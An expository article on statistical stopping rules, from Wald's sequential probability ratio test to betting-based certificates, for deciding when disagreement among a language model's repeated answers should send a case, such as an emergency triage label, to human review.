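# Sequential testing rules for deciding when disagreement among a model's sampled answers should trigger human review

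## The decision: accept, sample again or send to a person

A large language model usually picks each piece of its text partly at random, so two runs on the same question can end in different answers. Many systems put a question to the model several times and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning. Their designers must decide how many answers to collect and how much disagreement should trigger human review. Sequential analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with decisions made while data are still arriving, has offered tools for such choices since the 1940s. How well those tools suit language models depends on what the repeated answers are evidence of.

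Many emergency rooms triage patients with the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale that, according to *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), determines who is seen first. Suppose a hospital uses a simpler scale and asks a model to label an arriving patient "urgent" or "can wait" from the nurse's note. In ten runs, the model answers "urgent" seven times and "can wait" three times. The hospital can act on "urgent", run the model again, or ask a doctor to look at the note.

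*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) uses the same setting to motivate its stopping method, because the model's score there determines how soon a physician sees the patient. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to keep a person available. It tested six models on triage conversations that unfold turn by turn. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the reference labels and 0 means agreement no better than chance, the best model scored 0.295 and three expert clinicians scored 0.887 to 0.929. But human reviewers can be wrong too, and routine triage is much less reliable than those three experts. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (2026) cites studies in which only about 30 to 50 percent of severity ratings were correct.

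### Votes, mode and gap

Self-consistency is the practice of sampling a model repeatedly and taking the most common answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had models write out their reasoning before answering, drew 40 outputs per question and took a majority vote over the final answers. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5 percent with a single output, generated by always choosing the likeliest next piece of text, and 74.4 percent with the vote. Their explanation was that several lines of reasoning can lead to the right answer, while faulty ones tend to reach different wrong answers. The models in that experiment are long obsolete, but most later stopping methods still build on the vote.

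The votes are samples from the answer distribution, the model's probabilities of giving each possible answer to one question under one prompt and one group of settings. The most probable answer is the mode. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes self-consistency as using samples to estimate the mode. The gap is the mode's probability minus that of the second most probable answer, or $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$. If the model's true probabilities for the patient are 0.7 for "urgent" and 0.3 for the other answer, the mode is "urgent" and the gap is 0.4.

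*BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares each sample to a ball drawn from a bag whose contents are hidden, with the ball's colour representing the answer. Seven "urgent" answers out of ten are consistent with a bag that is 70 percent "urgent", but a bag divided evenly between two answers also produces a split at least as uneven as 7–3, in either direction, about 34 percent of the time. For a 70–30 split in a hundred draws, that chance drops below one in ten thousand. A 70/30 split therefore means little unless one knows how many samples produced it.

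### Counting different wordings as one answer

Counting votes requires sorting the answers into categories. Wang and colleagues assumed a fixed set of possible answers, and for arithmetic a short program could read off the number after "The answer is". A hospital can do something similar by giving the model a list of permitted labels, as Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) did in *ALLMTS* when they tested a model on telephone triage. Free-text answers are harder to count because a program that compares strings of characters would treat "See a doctor at once" and "needs immediate attention" as different votes, even though they mean the same thing.

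*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups two answers together when each entails the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. A second language model, or a smaller program built to detect entailment, compares the answers. How finely to group answers depends on the purpose. In one of the paper's examples, the procedure separated answers giving a full date from answers giving only the year, so it registered uncertainty where a reader would probably have seen none. For medical questions, *Calibrated?* (2026) instructs a model to group answers that recommend the same drug, diagnosis or management, and acknowledges that more than one grouping may be reasonable.

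Errors in grouping answers change the observed gap. Suppose four of the seven "urgent" answers are "within ten minutes" and three are "within the hour". If the program counts these as different answers, the count becomes 4–3–3 and the observed gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1. Merging answers that differ in substance has the opposite effect and overstates agreement. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found grouping accuracy of about 94 percent for short factual questions, with wordy refusals as the main source of error. That figure may not hold for triage advice, where a small change in wording can mean a different treatment.

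Once the answers are in groups, semantic entropy gives a single number for their spread. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it in three steps: sample, group by meaning, compute the entropy of the groups. With $p_c$ for the share of group $c$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c.$$

Entropy is 0 bits when the answers are unanimous, 1 bit when they split evenly between two answers, and about 0.88 bits for the patient's 70/30 split. Entropy and the gap can rank splits differently. A 70/10/10/10 split has a higher entropy than 70/30, about 1.36 bits, but its most common answer is easier to identify because the gap is 0.6 rather than 0.4. A rule that escalates on high entropy will therefore send different patients to the doctor than one that escalates on a small gap.

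Semantic entropy has some value as a warning sign. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten samples per question and measured how often a wrong answer received a higher score than a right one, which would be 0.5 by chance. The average across 30 combinations of task and model was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. They limit the method to errors that vary arbitrarily from run to run, so it does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

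### When repeated answers are not fresh draws

The calculations above assume that samples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Ota and colleagues state this as a formal assumption. In the bag analogy, each ball goes back before the next draw. Repeated runs of one model with the same prompt and settings, and with some randomness switched on, usually come close to meeting this assumption, but several common engineering choices violate it.

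A response cache stores a finished answer and returns a copy when an identical request arrives. Cloudflare's *Caching*, the manual for a gateway between applications and model providers, describes this arrangement. With the cache on, ten requests about the patient could produce one sample and nine copies, and the hospital would see ten matching answers based on a single sample. Cloudflare leaves the cache off by default and lets individual requests bypass it. Prompt caching has a similar name but does not cause this problem, because the system reuses its processing of the prompt and still generates a new response each time, according to OpenAI's documentation.

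Disagreement also depends on the model's temperature setting, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each piece of text. At zero the model always takes the likeliest piece, so repeats should be identical and carry no information about spread. In practice they often differ. In an experiment for Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He requested 1,000 outputs at temperature zero and got 80 distinct texts. They differed because the number of requests a server processes together varies with load and slightly changes the arithmetic. After correcting for this, he got 1,000 identical outputs. Disagreement at temperature zero therefore mostly reflects server traffic and is no substitute for sampling. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that this Anthropic model ignores temperature settings, so its users have to work with whatever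 spread the provider's configuration yields.

Changing the prompt between runs causes a different problem. *Can LLMs Rank?* notes that model outputs shift with the order in which cases appear, the length of the list and the framing of the request. If the hospital rewords its prompt between runs, it pools votes from several distributions, and the majority answer in the pool may not be the most likely answer under any single wording. New information has the same effect. Votes cast before the patient's blood test comes back are answers to a different question from those cast afterward.

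Independence in this sense covers only the randomness of the draws. All the samples come from the same model, so a gap in its knowledge can affect every vote, and drawing more independent samples would not fix it.

### Three actions and two mistakes

After each sample, the hospital can accept the leading answer, draw another sample, or send the case to a person (escalation). A stopping rule determines whether to continue sampling after each possible sequence of votes. The hospital also sets a sample budget, the maximum number of samples per question.

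False acceptance means acting on a wrong answer that no human has reviewed. In triage it takes two forms, which Janiszewski and colleagues measure separately. Under-triage assigns a patient too low an urgency and can leave a sick person at home, while over-triage assigns too high an urgency and fills emergency departments with people who could have waited. The opposite mistake is needless review, in which a doctor spends time on a case where the leading answer was right. A hospital can eliminate false acceptance by reviewing every case, or needless review by reviewing none, but it is difficult to keep both low at once.

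Sampling again can settle the decision for some patients, but it costs money and, in an emergency room, takes minutes. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for both with a fee for every query and a penalty that grows with the total waiting time.

The simplest stopping rule draws the same number of samples for every question. For questions with two possible answers, the binomial distribution shows how poorly a single sample size suits them all.

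| Answer distribution | Gap | Chance that the majority of 5 is the mode | Chance that the majority of 11 is the mode | Samples for a chance of about 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | 0.9 | 99.9% | over 99.99% | 1 |
| 70/30 | 0.4 | 83.7% | 92.2% | 15 |
| 55/45 | 0.1 | 59.3% | 63.3% | about 270 |

A hospital that always draws eleven samples wastes nearly all of them on the first kind of patient, and on the third kind it still picks the less probable answer more than a third of the time. The number of samples needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the two answers' probabilities, so halving the gap means drawing about four times as many samples. Nobody knows the gap before sampling starts, which is a reason to use the votes so far to decide when to stop, as Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test does with observations when choosing between two hypotheses.

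Li and colleagues found that when each answer carries only a weak signal, the best plan fixed in advance costs four times as much as the best sequential plan. Their result applies to questions with two possible answers and assumes that every model consulted is right more often than wrong, whichever answer is true.

### Which answer the model favours, and whether it is right

That assumption merges two questions, which answer the model favours and whether that answer is right. Repeated sampling can settle the first to any precision the hospital is willing to pay for. The second is a medical question, and the votes are evidence about it only to the extent that the model tends to be right when its answers agree. Ota and colleagues state explicitly that their guarantee concerns the mode, not correctness. Liu and colleagues add that when the model's most probable answer is wrong, their rule identifies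 it with the same confidence as a right one.

Suppose that, for this patient, the model answers "urgent" 70 percent of the time and "can wait" 30 percent. If "urgent" is correct, a single sample is right 70 percent of the time and a majority of eleven is right 92 percent. If "can wait" is correct, a single sample is right 30 percent of the time, a majority of five 16 percent and a majority of eleven 8 percent, so adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. This probably explains why, in earlier experiments reported by *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026), extra model calls improved results on easy questions and worsened them on hard ones. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) likewise does not accept agreement as a general stand-in for correctness.

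A model's sampled answers can all agree and still be wrong. Janiszewski and colleagues ran GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, ten times on each of 50 written telephone-triage scenarios. In ten scenarios the answer changed between runs. In the other forty all ten runs agreed, but in twelve of those the unanimous answer was wrong. A hospital that accepted every unanimous answer would therefore have been wrong in 30 percent of the accepted cases. These are self-consistent errors, meaning wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample. The 30 percent figure should be read with caution because the unaided model was the baseline in a test of the researchers' own system, the scenarios were synthetic, and the correct answers came from commercial nursing guidelines that the model had not been given. Some of the errors may reflect a different convention about urgency, and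 most leaned towards caution. Even so, no stopping rule based only on the votes could have distinguished those twelve cases from the other unanimous ones.

The three approaches to the decision differ in which of the two questions they address. The first tests the votes by sampling until it can identify the model's favoured answer with a small, stated chance of error. For the patient above, it would eventually settle on "urgent", whether or not that is correct. The second, selective prediction, compares the expected harm of acting on "urgent" without review with the cost of a doctor's time, and escalates when the harm is greater. The third, the conformal approach, uses a calibration set of past patients whose correct urgency is known to set how much agreement the hospital should require before accepting an answer for the next patient.

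## Wald's sequential test and Bayesian stopping rules applied to a model's votes

Sequential testing requires a rule for how much agreement is enough, because the votes determine how many samples a question gets. Lee, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *CONSOL* that it is common to draw 40 or 64 samples even when the first answers agree.

### A running ratio and two boundaries

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, supplied such a rule for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses. Suppose the hospital knows that the model favours one label by 70 to 30 but does not know which. Under hypothesis $H_1$ the model answers "urgent" with probability 0.7, and under $H_0$ with probability 0.3. After each vote $x_i$, the hospital updates the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the votes so far are under $H_1$ than under $H_0$:

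$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid H_1)}{P(x_i \mid H_0)}.$$

Before sampling starts, the hospital fixes a lower boundary $A$ and an upper boundary $B$. It accepts $H_1$ if the ratio rises to $B$, accepts $H_0$ if the ratio falls to $A$, and draws another sample while the ratio lies between them.

The boundaries follow from the errors the hospital will tolerate. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of accepting $H_1$ when $H_0$ is true, and $\beta$ the chance of accepting $H_0$ when $H_1$ is true. Every sequence of votes that ends at the upper boundary is at least $B$ times as probable under $H_1$ as under $H_0$. Adding up all those sequences gives $1-\beta \ge B\alpha$, and the same reasoning at the lower boundary gives $\beta \le A(1-\alpha)$. Treating both as equalities yields the standard settings:

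$$B = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad A = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

With both errors at 5 percent, $B$ is 19 and $A$ is 1/19.

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as the sequential probability ratio test's needs fewer samples on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Even a test that takes more samples under one hypothesis cannot beat this average under the other without higher error rates, though the MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) point out that one might have expected such a trade to be possible. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the test cuts the average number of samples by half or more in many cases, compared with a fixed sample size.

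The theorem requires independent samples from one unchanging distribution and hypotheses that each state the probabilities exactly. It guarantees the smallest average number of samples only if one of the two hypotheses is true. A real model's votes may split 55/45 or 90/10, and when the split falls between the two hypotheses, the average can even exceed the size of the corresponding fixed sample.

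### A lead of four votes

In the triage example, each "urgent" vote multiplies the ratio by 7/3 and each "can wait" vote multiplies it by 3/7. Opposite votes cancel, so the ratio depends only on the lead. On a logarithmic scale, each net vote adds $\ln(7/3) \approx 0.85$, and the boundary is $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$. A lead of three gives 2.54 and a lead of four gives 3.39, so the test stops when one answer leads by four votes. The patient whose ten runs split 7–3 would have had a decision by the tenth run.

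Because votes come in whole numbers, the ratio overshoots the boundary and the actual error is below 5 percent. Let $p$ be the model's probability of its favoured answer and $k$ the lead at which sampling stops. Then

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{k}}, \qquad \text{average samples} = \frac{k\,(1-2\cdot\text{error})}{2p-1}.$$

The second formula divides the average final lead by the average lead gained per sample. For $k=4$ the two formulas give the following results, with the tie worked out separately.

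| True split | Chance of picking the less probable answer | Average samples |
|---|---|---|
| 95/5 | under 0.001% | 4.4 |
| 70/30 | 3.3% | 9.3 |
| 55/45 | 31% | 15 |
| 50/50 | neither is less probable; the pick is random | 16 |

A fixed vote needs 19 samples to reduce the error at 70/30 to 3.3 percent, about twice as many as the sequential rule. For the 55/45 patient, neither hypothesis is true, and sampling stops after about 15 votes, although a reliable verdict on that split takes about 270. The likelihood ratio depends only on the lead, so a count of 104–100 satisfies the rule just as 4–0 does. A 104–100 count suggests that the model is close to undecided, but the test cannot return that result.

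When the model is equally likely to give either answer, the lead drifts up and down until it reaches four, and each answer wins half the time. The test can only return "urgent" or "can wait", so used alone it would never send a patient to a doctor on the grounds that the model's answers were split. The hospital would have to add a sample budget or a third outcome before disagreement could trigger a review.

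Wald's boundaries allow a different error rate for each answer, which suits triage. If the hospital tolerates a 1 percent chance of accepting "can wait" when the model's more probable answer is "urgent", and a 5 percent chance of the reverse error, it needs a lead of four votes to accept "urgent" and six to accept "can wait". These rates cover only errors in identifying the model's more probable answer and don't measure how often that answer is wrong for the patient.

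For vote splits that fall between the two hypotheses, the Encyclopedia describes a variant that Lorden introduced in 1976. It adds a middle hypothesis, here an even split, and runs two tests side by side. Sampling stops once the votes are, say, 20 times as probable under the even split as under one of the original hypotheses, and the hospital rejects that hypothesis. In the triage example, "urgent" would need six straight votes at the start, but the required lead shrinks as votes accumulate, and by the 31st sample a lead of one is enough. One of the two labels must be ahead after 31 votes, so sampling never goes further, though the test still always chooses one of them.

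### Leads of three in practice

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a lead rule to complete the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. For each move they sampled OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini until one answer led by three, and the system made no mistakes. Such a small lead can be enough because, by the error formula, if a single sample errs once in a thousand, the rule picks the wrong move about once in a billion. Nearly all the sampling took place in the first three rounds, although one move took 18.

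The puzzle was a favourable case. The prompt contained the strategy, so each sample only had to follow a simple instruction, and the researchers could measure the error rate beforehand on moves with known answers. Two runs over 10,000 moves had no errors in common. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded overlong and badly formatted responses, because these tended to accompany errors that recurred on the same move. Their method requires the correct answer to be more likely than any wrong one, and a hospital cannot assume this for a difficult patient.

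ConSol, the method of Lee and colleagues, applies Wald's ratio to questions with many possible answers. It keeps only the two most frequent answers and tests whether the model is equally likely to give either. If $p'$ is the leading answer's share of the votes for those two, the hypotheses are $p'=0.5$ and $p'=0.5001$. The researchers chose a second value so close to one half to make the test respond to small differences. At ordinary error settings, however, the test would require a lead of more than 14,000 votes. They therefore raised $\beta$ to 0.949976, arguing that when no answer dominates, the leading one is often wrong and further sampling helps little.

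With these settings, the test in effect stops when one answer leads by three votes. The upper boundary is about 1.0005 and each net vote multiplies the ratio by about 1.0002, so it takes at least three net votes to cross. The lower boundary, where the test would conclude that no answer dominates, is practically unreachable. When the top two answers are level, the ratio falls so slowly that reaching the boundary would take more than 1,200 votes, and ConSol stops at 256. The nominal 5 percent error rate also does not hold. When two answers are equally likely, one of them gets three votes ahead after nine samples on average, so the rule names a leader almost every time.

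In one of the paper's examples, a closely related variant of ConSol stopped after 63 samples on a competition mathematics problem, with nine votes for the leading answer and six for each of three rivals. The leading answer was correct. ConSol would have treated the vote as settled, but a hospital would still want a doctor to review a split like that.

Across five pairings of a model with a benchmark, ConSol used 64 to 89 percent fewer tokens than drawing 40 samples per question. Accuracy stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the full 40-sample vote in four of the pairings. In the fifth, it rose from 70 to 80 percent, a difference of three questions on a 30-question exam. The models tested, o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini, are long out of date, and the percentages would differ for models whose sampled answers agree more or less often.

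### Starting from a prior

Adaptive-Consistency, which *Let's Sample Step by Step* (2023) introduced two years before ConSol, works with the probability that the current leader is really ahead of the runner-up. Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Adaptive Self-Consistency for Efficient Sampling in LLM Reasoning*, restate the rule. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the votes for the two leading answers and $p$ the first answer's true share of the two. If every value of $p$ is equally plausible beforehand, the votes turn that flat prior into a Beta distribution, and sampling stops when

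$$P(p > \tfrac12 \mid v_1, v_2) = 1 - I_{1/2}(v_1+1,\; v_2+1) \ge 0.95,$$

where $I_{1/2}$ is the share of the Beta distribution that lies below one half.

Under Adaptive-Consistency, three unanimous votes give a probability of 93.8 percent and four give 96.9, so an easy patient needs four samples. The 7–3 patient is at 88.7 percent and needs more votes. A count of 9–3 would be enough. After 100 samples, the rule requires about 59–41. The required lead grows because a flat prior allows for near-even splits, which Wald's two hypotheses exclude. A 52–48 count passes the lead-of-four rule but gives only about 65 percent under Adaptive-Consistency.

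Lee and colleagues object that Adaptive-Consistency does not control its error rate when it checks the votes after every sample. Each check is another opportunity for a convincing lead to arise by chance. The 95 percent figure holds on average over questions whose splits are spread evenly, but the error rate can be much higher when the split is close. E-processes, which are running measures of evidence designed for repeated checking, address this problem.

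Early-stopping self-consistency uses no probability model. As Li and colleagues define it, sampling stops when the last few answers, a "window", are all the same, and otherwise continues to a cap. Suppose the hospital checks successive blocks of four votes and accepts the first unanimous block. At 70/30, it accepts the less probable answer 3.3 percent of the time, exactly the same error rate as the lead-of-four rule. But it needs about 16 samples on average instead of 9.3, because the window rule ignores the evidence in blocks that split 3–1.

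A flat prior leaves out the hospital's past data on its model's votes. If past patients nearly always produced 95/5 splits, a single vote identifies the favoured answer with 95 percent probability. If every past split was 70/30, the odds that the leading answer is the favoured one are $(7/3)^d$ at a lead of $d$ votes, and a 95 percent threshold reproduces the lead-of-four rule.

Past cases usually vary in how evenly the model's votes split. Suppose the split is 95/5 for nine patients in ten and 55/45 for the rest. After two matching votes, there is a 97 percent chance that they picked the model's more probable answer. One vote each way raises the chance that the patient is in the difficult tenth from 10 to 37 percent, so the votes also give information about how hard the case is. The prior can mislead when a patient is unlike those in the history. If it was built only from 95/5 cases, the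 hospital stops after one vote, and for a 55/45 patient that vote is for the less probable answer 45 percent of the time.

A Bayesian stopping rule from 2026 learns its prior from how the model's answers split on earlier questions, without needing the correct answers. Its developers reported similar accuracy with up to 50 percent fewer calls to the model. Li and Li (*From Discovery to Decision*, 2026) tested the rule independently, using a prior fitted on 32 questions with eight answers each. On 1,200 multiple-choice questions with up to 16 answers each, the rule changed one small model's final answer 22 times and lowered its accuracy by 0.75 percentage points, while Adaptive-Consistency changed one answer. In a separate timing test on 32 questions with a smaller model, building the prior used more tokens than the rule saved, though this overhead would matter less over a longer run of questions.

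Some rules also weight each vote by the model's confidence in that response. *CGES* combines the confidences into a probability for each candidate answer and stops when one passes a threshold. With two possible answers, a vote with confidence $C$ multiplies the odds by $C/(1-C)$, so a vote at 0.9 counts about as much as 2.6 votes at 0.7. Averaged over five reasoning benchmarks, the method cut calls by 69.4 percent with accuracy within 0.06 points of the full vote. Kim and colleagues accept even a single response if its confidence is high enough. On grade-school mathematics with Google's Gemma-3-4B, their method cut computation by 71 percent, against 62.5 percent for Adaptive-Consistency, at almost the same accuracy. These gains depend on confidence tracking correctness, and a wrong first response with high confidence would end the sampling before any disagreement could appear.

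### Calls saved and answers changed

Li and Li compared several of these rules on identical votes. They stored 2,000 sequences of 16 votes from five small models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and replayed each sequence to see where each rule would have stopped. They measured the harm from stopping early by how often it produced a different answer from the full 16 votes.

Their own rule stops sampling only when the remaining votes cannot change the winner. If "urgent" leads 9–2 with five samples left, "can wait" can reach at most seven votes, so "urgent" must win. This requires no assumptions about probabilities or independence. A second group of rules forecasts the remaining votes from those already cast and stops when the estimated chance that the winner will change falls below a chosen limit.

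| Stopping rule | Calls saved | Answers changed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked result | 28.4% | 0% | 0 |
| Adaptive-Consistency, threshold 0.99 | 25.4% | 0% | 0 |
| Adaptive-Consistency, threshold 0.95 | 40.8% | 0.30% | +0.10 |
| Adaptive-Consistency, threshold 0.90 | 51.7% | 1.55% | +0.10 |
| Early-stopping self-consistency, window of 4 | 37.2% | 0.45% | +0.05 |
| Early-stopping self-consistency, window of 8 | 15.3% | 0% | 0 |
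| Forecast, limit 0.5% | 55.8% | 2.10% | −0.05 |
| Forecast, limit 5% | 72.5% | 7.85% | −1.45 |
| Forecast, limit 20% | 83.4% | 17.60% | −3.85 |

Adaptive-Consistency at 0.95 looks like a good tradeoff here, saving two calls in five and changing about one answer in 330. The forecasting rule exceeded its nominal limit, changing the answer in 2.1 percent of cases when the limit was 0.5 percent. A few votes give a poor estimate of the model's probabilities, and the prior matters a great deal. With a weaker prior, the forecasting rule stopped after the first vote every time and changed 30.7 percent of the answers.

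Only the locked result guarantees no changes, but it requires more calls. Li and Li proved that for large budgets its saving approaches $m/(1+m)$, where $m$ is the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable answers. The saving is 29 percent for a 70/30 patient and 9 percent for a 55/45 patient, and it can never exceed half. Statistical rules can save far more when answers are nearly unanimous. In another replay, on mathematics problems with a model that reasons at length before answering, Adaptive-Consistency skipped 84.5 percent of 32 calls with no changes.

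A sequential rule can take longer than a fixed vote even when it makes fewer calls, because it must wait for results before deciding whether to continue, while a fixed vote can run all its samples at once. On 48 fresh MMLU-Pro questions, 16 parallel samples took about 40 seconds per question. Adaptive-Consistency, drawing four at a time, averaged 6.3 calls but took 58 seconds, and the locked-result rule took 89. An emergency department may prefer to pay for the extra calls to get an answer sooner. As a compromise, ConSol launches in parallel the smallest number of samples that could end the test, typically two or three.

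### Matching the full vote and being right

The replay uses the 16-vote winner as the standard. That makes sense for a hospital that already trusts the full vote and wants the same answer from fewer votes. But a rule can match the full vote and still be wrong about the patient, and Li and Li note that their guarantee preserves errors along with correct answers. Changing the full vote's answer also doesn't always lose a correct one. The forecast with a 5 percent limit changed 7.85 percent of answers but lowered accuracy by only 1.45 points, so many of the changes must have replaced a wrong answer with a right one or with another wrong one.

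Taking more samples does not close the gap between matching the full vote's winner and getting the right answer. In public data that Li and Li reanalysed, Meta's Llama-3-70B answered competition mathematics problems thousands of times each. Going from 16 samples to 1,024 raised the share of problems on which the right answer appeared at least once from 80.0 to 95.2 percent, but the accuracy of the vote stayed near 60 percent. A stopping rule that always reproduced the winner of the 1,024-sample vote would still be wrong on about two problems in five, however many samples it saved.

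None of the replayed rules sends a question to a person, either. When the budget runs out, each returns the most common of the 16 answers, however close the count. The percentages in the table therefore measure how much computing the rules save, and a hospital cannot use them to predict how many patients its doctors would see or which errors those doctors would catch.

One could instead use Wald's test to decide which answer is true. The error rate would then measure how often the answer about the patient is wrong, which is what the hospital cares about. Li and colleagues do this for questions with two possible answers, assuming that each model's accuracy is known for each possible true answer. They show that when the required reliability is very high, sampling from two models comes close to the lowest possible cost. One model is especially informative when the first answer is true and the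 other when the second is, and the rule samples from whichever suits the answer that currently leads.

This approach requires a much stronger independence assumption. Each response must be an independent observation of the truth, with the same accuracy for every patient in the class. Under that assumption, if a model is right 70 percent of the time and the odds start even, ten matching runs raise the odds that their answer is correct to about 4,800 to 1. But runs on one patient share the model's misreading of that patient, so the real odds can be far lower, as the unanimous errors in Janiszewski and colleagues' telephone-triage test showed.

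## Stopping rules whose error bound holds at every look

The error bound of an ordinary significance test holds for only one look at the data. Suppose the model is equally likely to answer "urgent" and "can wait", so that declaring either answer the mode is a mistake. The hospital declares the leading answer the mode if an evenly divided model would produce a split at least as uneven as the observed one no more than 5 percent of the time. If the hospital draws 20 samples and tests once, it makes this mistake 4.1 percent of the time. If it tests after every sample, the chance that it has already made the mistake is 5.5 percent by the tenth sample, 10.7 percent by the twentieth, 17 percent by the fiftieth and more than 20 percent by the hundredth. With no limit on sampling, the mistake is certain, because the lead eventually drifts far enough to cross the threshold.

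Lee and colleagues criticised Adaptive-Consistency for this weakness. With its 95 percent threshold, the method picks a leader within 16 votes on 29 percent of questions whose answers are evenly divided.

One fix is to divide the 5 percent error allowance among all possible looks, which makes each test stricter. Jain, Nair and colleagues (2021) note in *PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences* that such rules still need tuning, because someone must choose how fast the allowance shrinks from look to look. In their experiments, a rule based on betting needed fewer samples than every rule of this kind they tried.

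### A bet on the next answer

Imagine a bettor who starts with one unit of money and believes that the model favours "urgent" over "can wait". Before each sample the bettor stakes a fraction $b$ of current wealth on "urgent". An "urgent" vote multiplies the wealth by $1+b$, a "can wait" vote multiplies it by $1-b$, and any other answer leaves it unchanged. After $F$ votes for "urgent" and $A$ votes for "can wait", the wealth is

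$$W = (1+b)^{F}\,(1-b)^{A}.$$

If the model gives the two answers with probabilities $p_u$ and $p_w$, each sample multiplies the bettor's wealth by $1 + b(p_u - p_w)$ on average. When "urgent" is no more probable than "can wait", this average is at most 1, so the bettor cannot expect to gain. Large values of the wealth, which is an e-process, are therefore evidence that "urgent" is the more probable answer.

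Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often luck alone can produce large winnings. In a fair or unfavourable game, the probability that a bettor's wealth, starting from one unit, ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. If the bettor had more than a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20 units, planning to stop there would yield more than one unit on average, which is impossible in such a game. The bound covers the whole run, so the hospital can check the wealth after every sample and stop whenever it likes. A rule with this property is called anytime-valid.

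For a 5 percent error rate, the threshold is 20. With $b = 0.5$, eight unanimous "urgent" votes bring the wealth to 25.6, while seven bring it to only 17.1. Reaching the threshold takes ten "urgent" votes if there is one opposing vote, and thirteen if there are three. For the patient whose votes split 7–3, the wealth is only 2.1.

Wald's likelihood ratio can also be read as a bettor's wealth, but with the hypotheses used earlier, the bet is fair only if the true split is 30/70. If the model's answers are evenly split, the ratio grows by 38 percent per sample on average, and Ville's inequality no longer limits the probability that it becomes large.

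Protecting against an even split takes many more samples. Ota and colleagues show that the wealth grows fastest when $b$ equals the gap divided by the sum of the two probabilities, which is 0.4 for a 70/30 patient. With that bet, the hospital needs nearly 40 samples on average, compared with 9.3 under the lead-of-four rule. For a 55/45 patient, the best bet is 0.1 and the hospital needs about 600 samples on average. In return, the chance of wrongly certifying "urgent" for an evenly divided patient stays below 5 percent however long the sampling lasts.

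Nobody knows the best $b$ in advance, and with a bad choice the test may never produce a certificate, although its error bound still holds. At 55/45, for example, a bettor who always stakes half the current wealth loses about 8.5 percent of it per sample in the long run, even though "urgent" is the mode. Practical rules therefore divide the starting unit among many bettors with different stakes and add up their wealth. The total is still an e-process, and the bettors with suitable stakes soon hold most of it.

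### PPR-1v1: any listed answer can win

Jain and colleagues derive their rule from a confidence sequence, a range of plausible values recalculated after every sample. With 95 percent probability, all the ranges contain the true value. When there are two possible answers, they start from a flat prior over the first answer's probability and update it with each vote. A value leaves the range when its posterior density falls to 5 percent of its prior density. At the true value, the ratio of prior to posterior density behaves like wealth in a fair game, so Ville's inequality applies.

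Sampling stops once the range no longer contains one half. If the two leading answers have $v_1$ and $v_2$ votes, $n = v_1 + v_2$, and the model has $K$ possible answers, PPR-1v1 stops when

$$\frac{(n+1)\binom{n}{v_1}}{2^{n}} \;\le\; \frac{\delta}{K-1},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted error. With two labels and a 5 percent error, this takes eight unanimous votes, or 16 against 3. The second figure is stricter than the 13–3 above because a flat prior amounts to spreading the money over every possible stake on either label.

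The division by $K-1$ accounts for the comparisons between the mode and each of its rivals, and it adds few samples. The number of unanimous votes needed to stop rises from eight to ten for a five-level triage scale, and to fifteen for a list of a hundred answers. Jain and colleagues prove that as the permitted error approaches zero, the average number of samples approaches the theoretical minimum.

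PPR-1v1 certifies that the answer it returns is the mode. The hospital does not have to specify an expected answer beforehand, but it needs to know how many answers are possible. This suits a fixed list of labels, but a model that writes free-text advice has no such list and may give a new answer as late as the fiftieth sample.

### The Martingale Majority Certificate: the leader against two opponents

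*Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) introduces the Martingale Majority Certificate, a stopping rule for models whose possible answers can't be counted in advance. "Martingale" is the mathematical term for wealth in a fair game. The rule sorts votes into the current leader, the runner-up and everything else. One bettor backs the leader against the runner-up, and another backs it against everything else combined. For a 5 percent error, sampling stops when both bettors have reached 20 units.

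Combining the remaining answers avoids listing them, because a leader that outweighs them together must outweigh each one. But it also makes the requirement stricter than necessary. Suppose the model gives one answer 30 percent of the time, a second 10 percent, and thirty others 2 percent each. The mode is obvious, yet the thirty rare answers add up to 60 percent, so a bet on the leader against them loses. Ota and colleagues prove that the rule certifies such a distribution with probability no larger than its permitted error.

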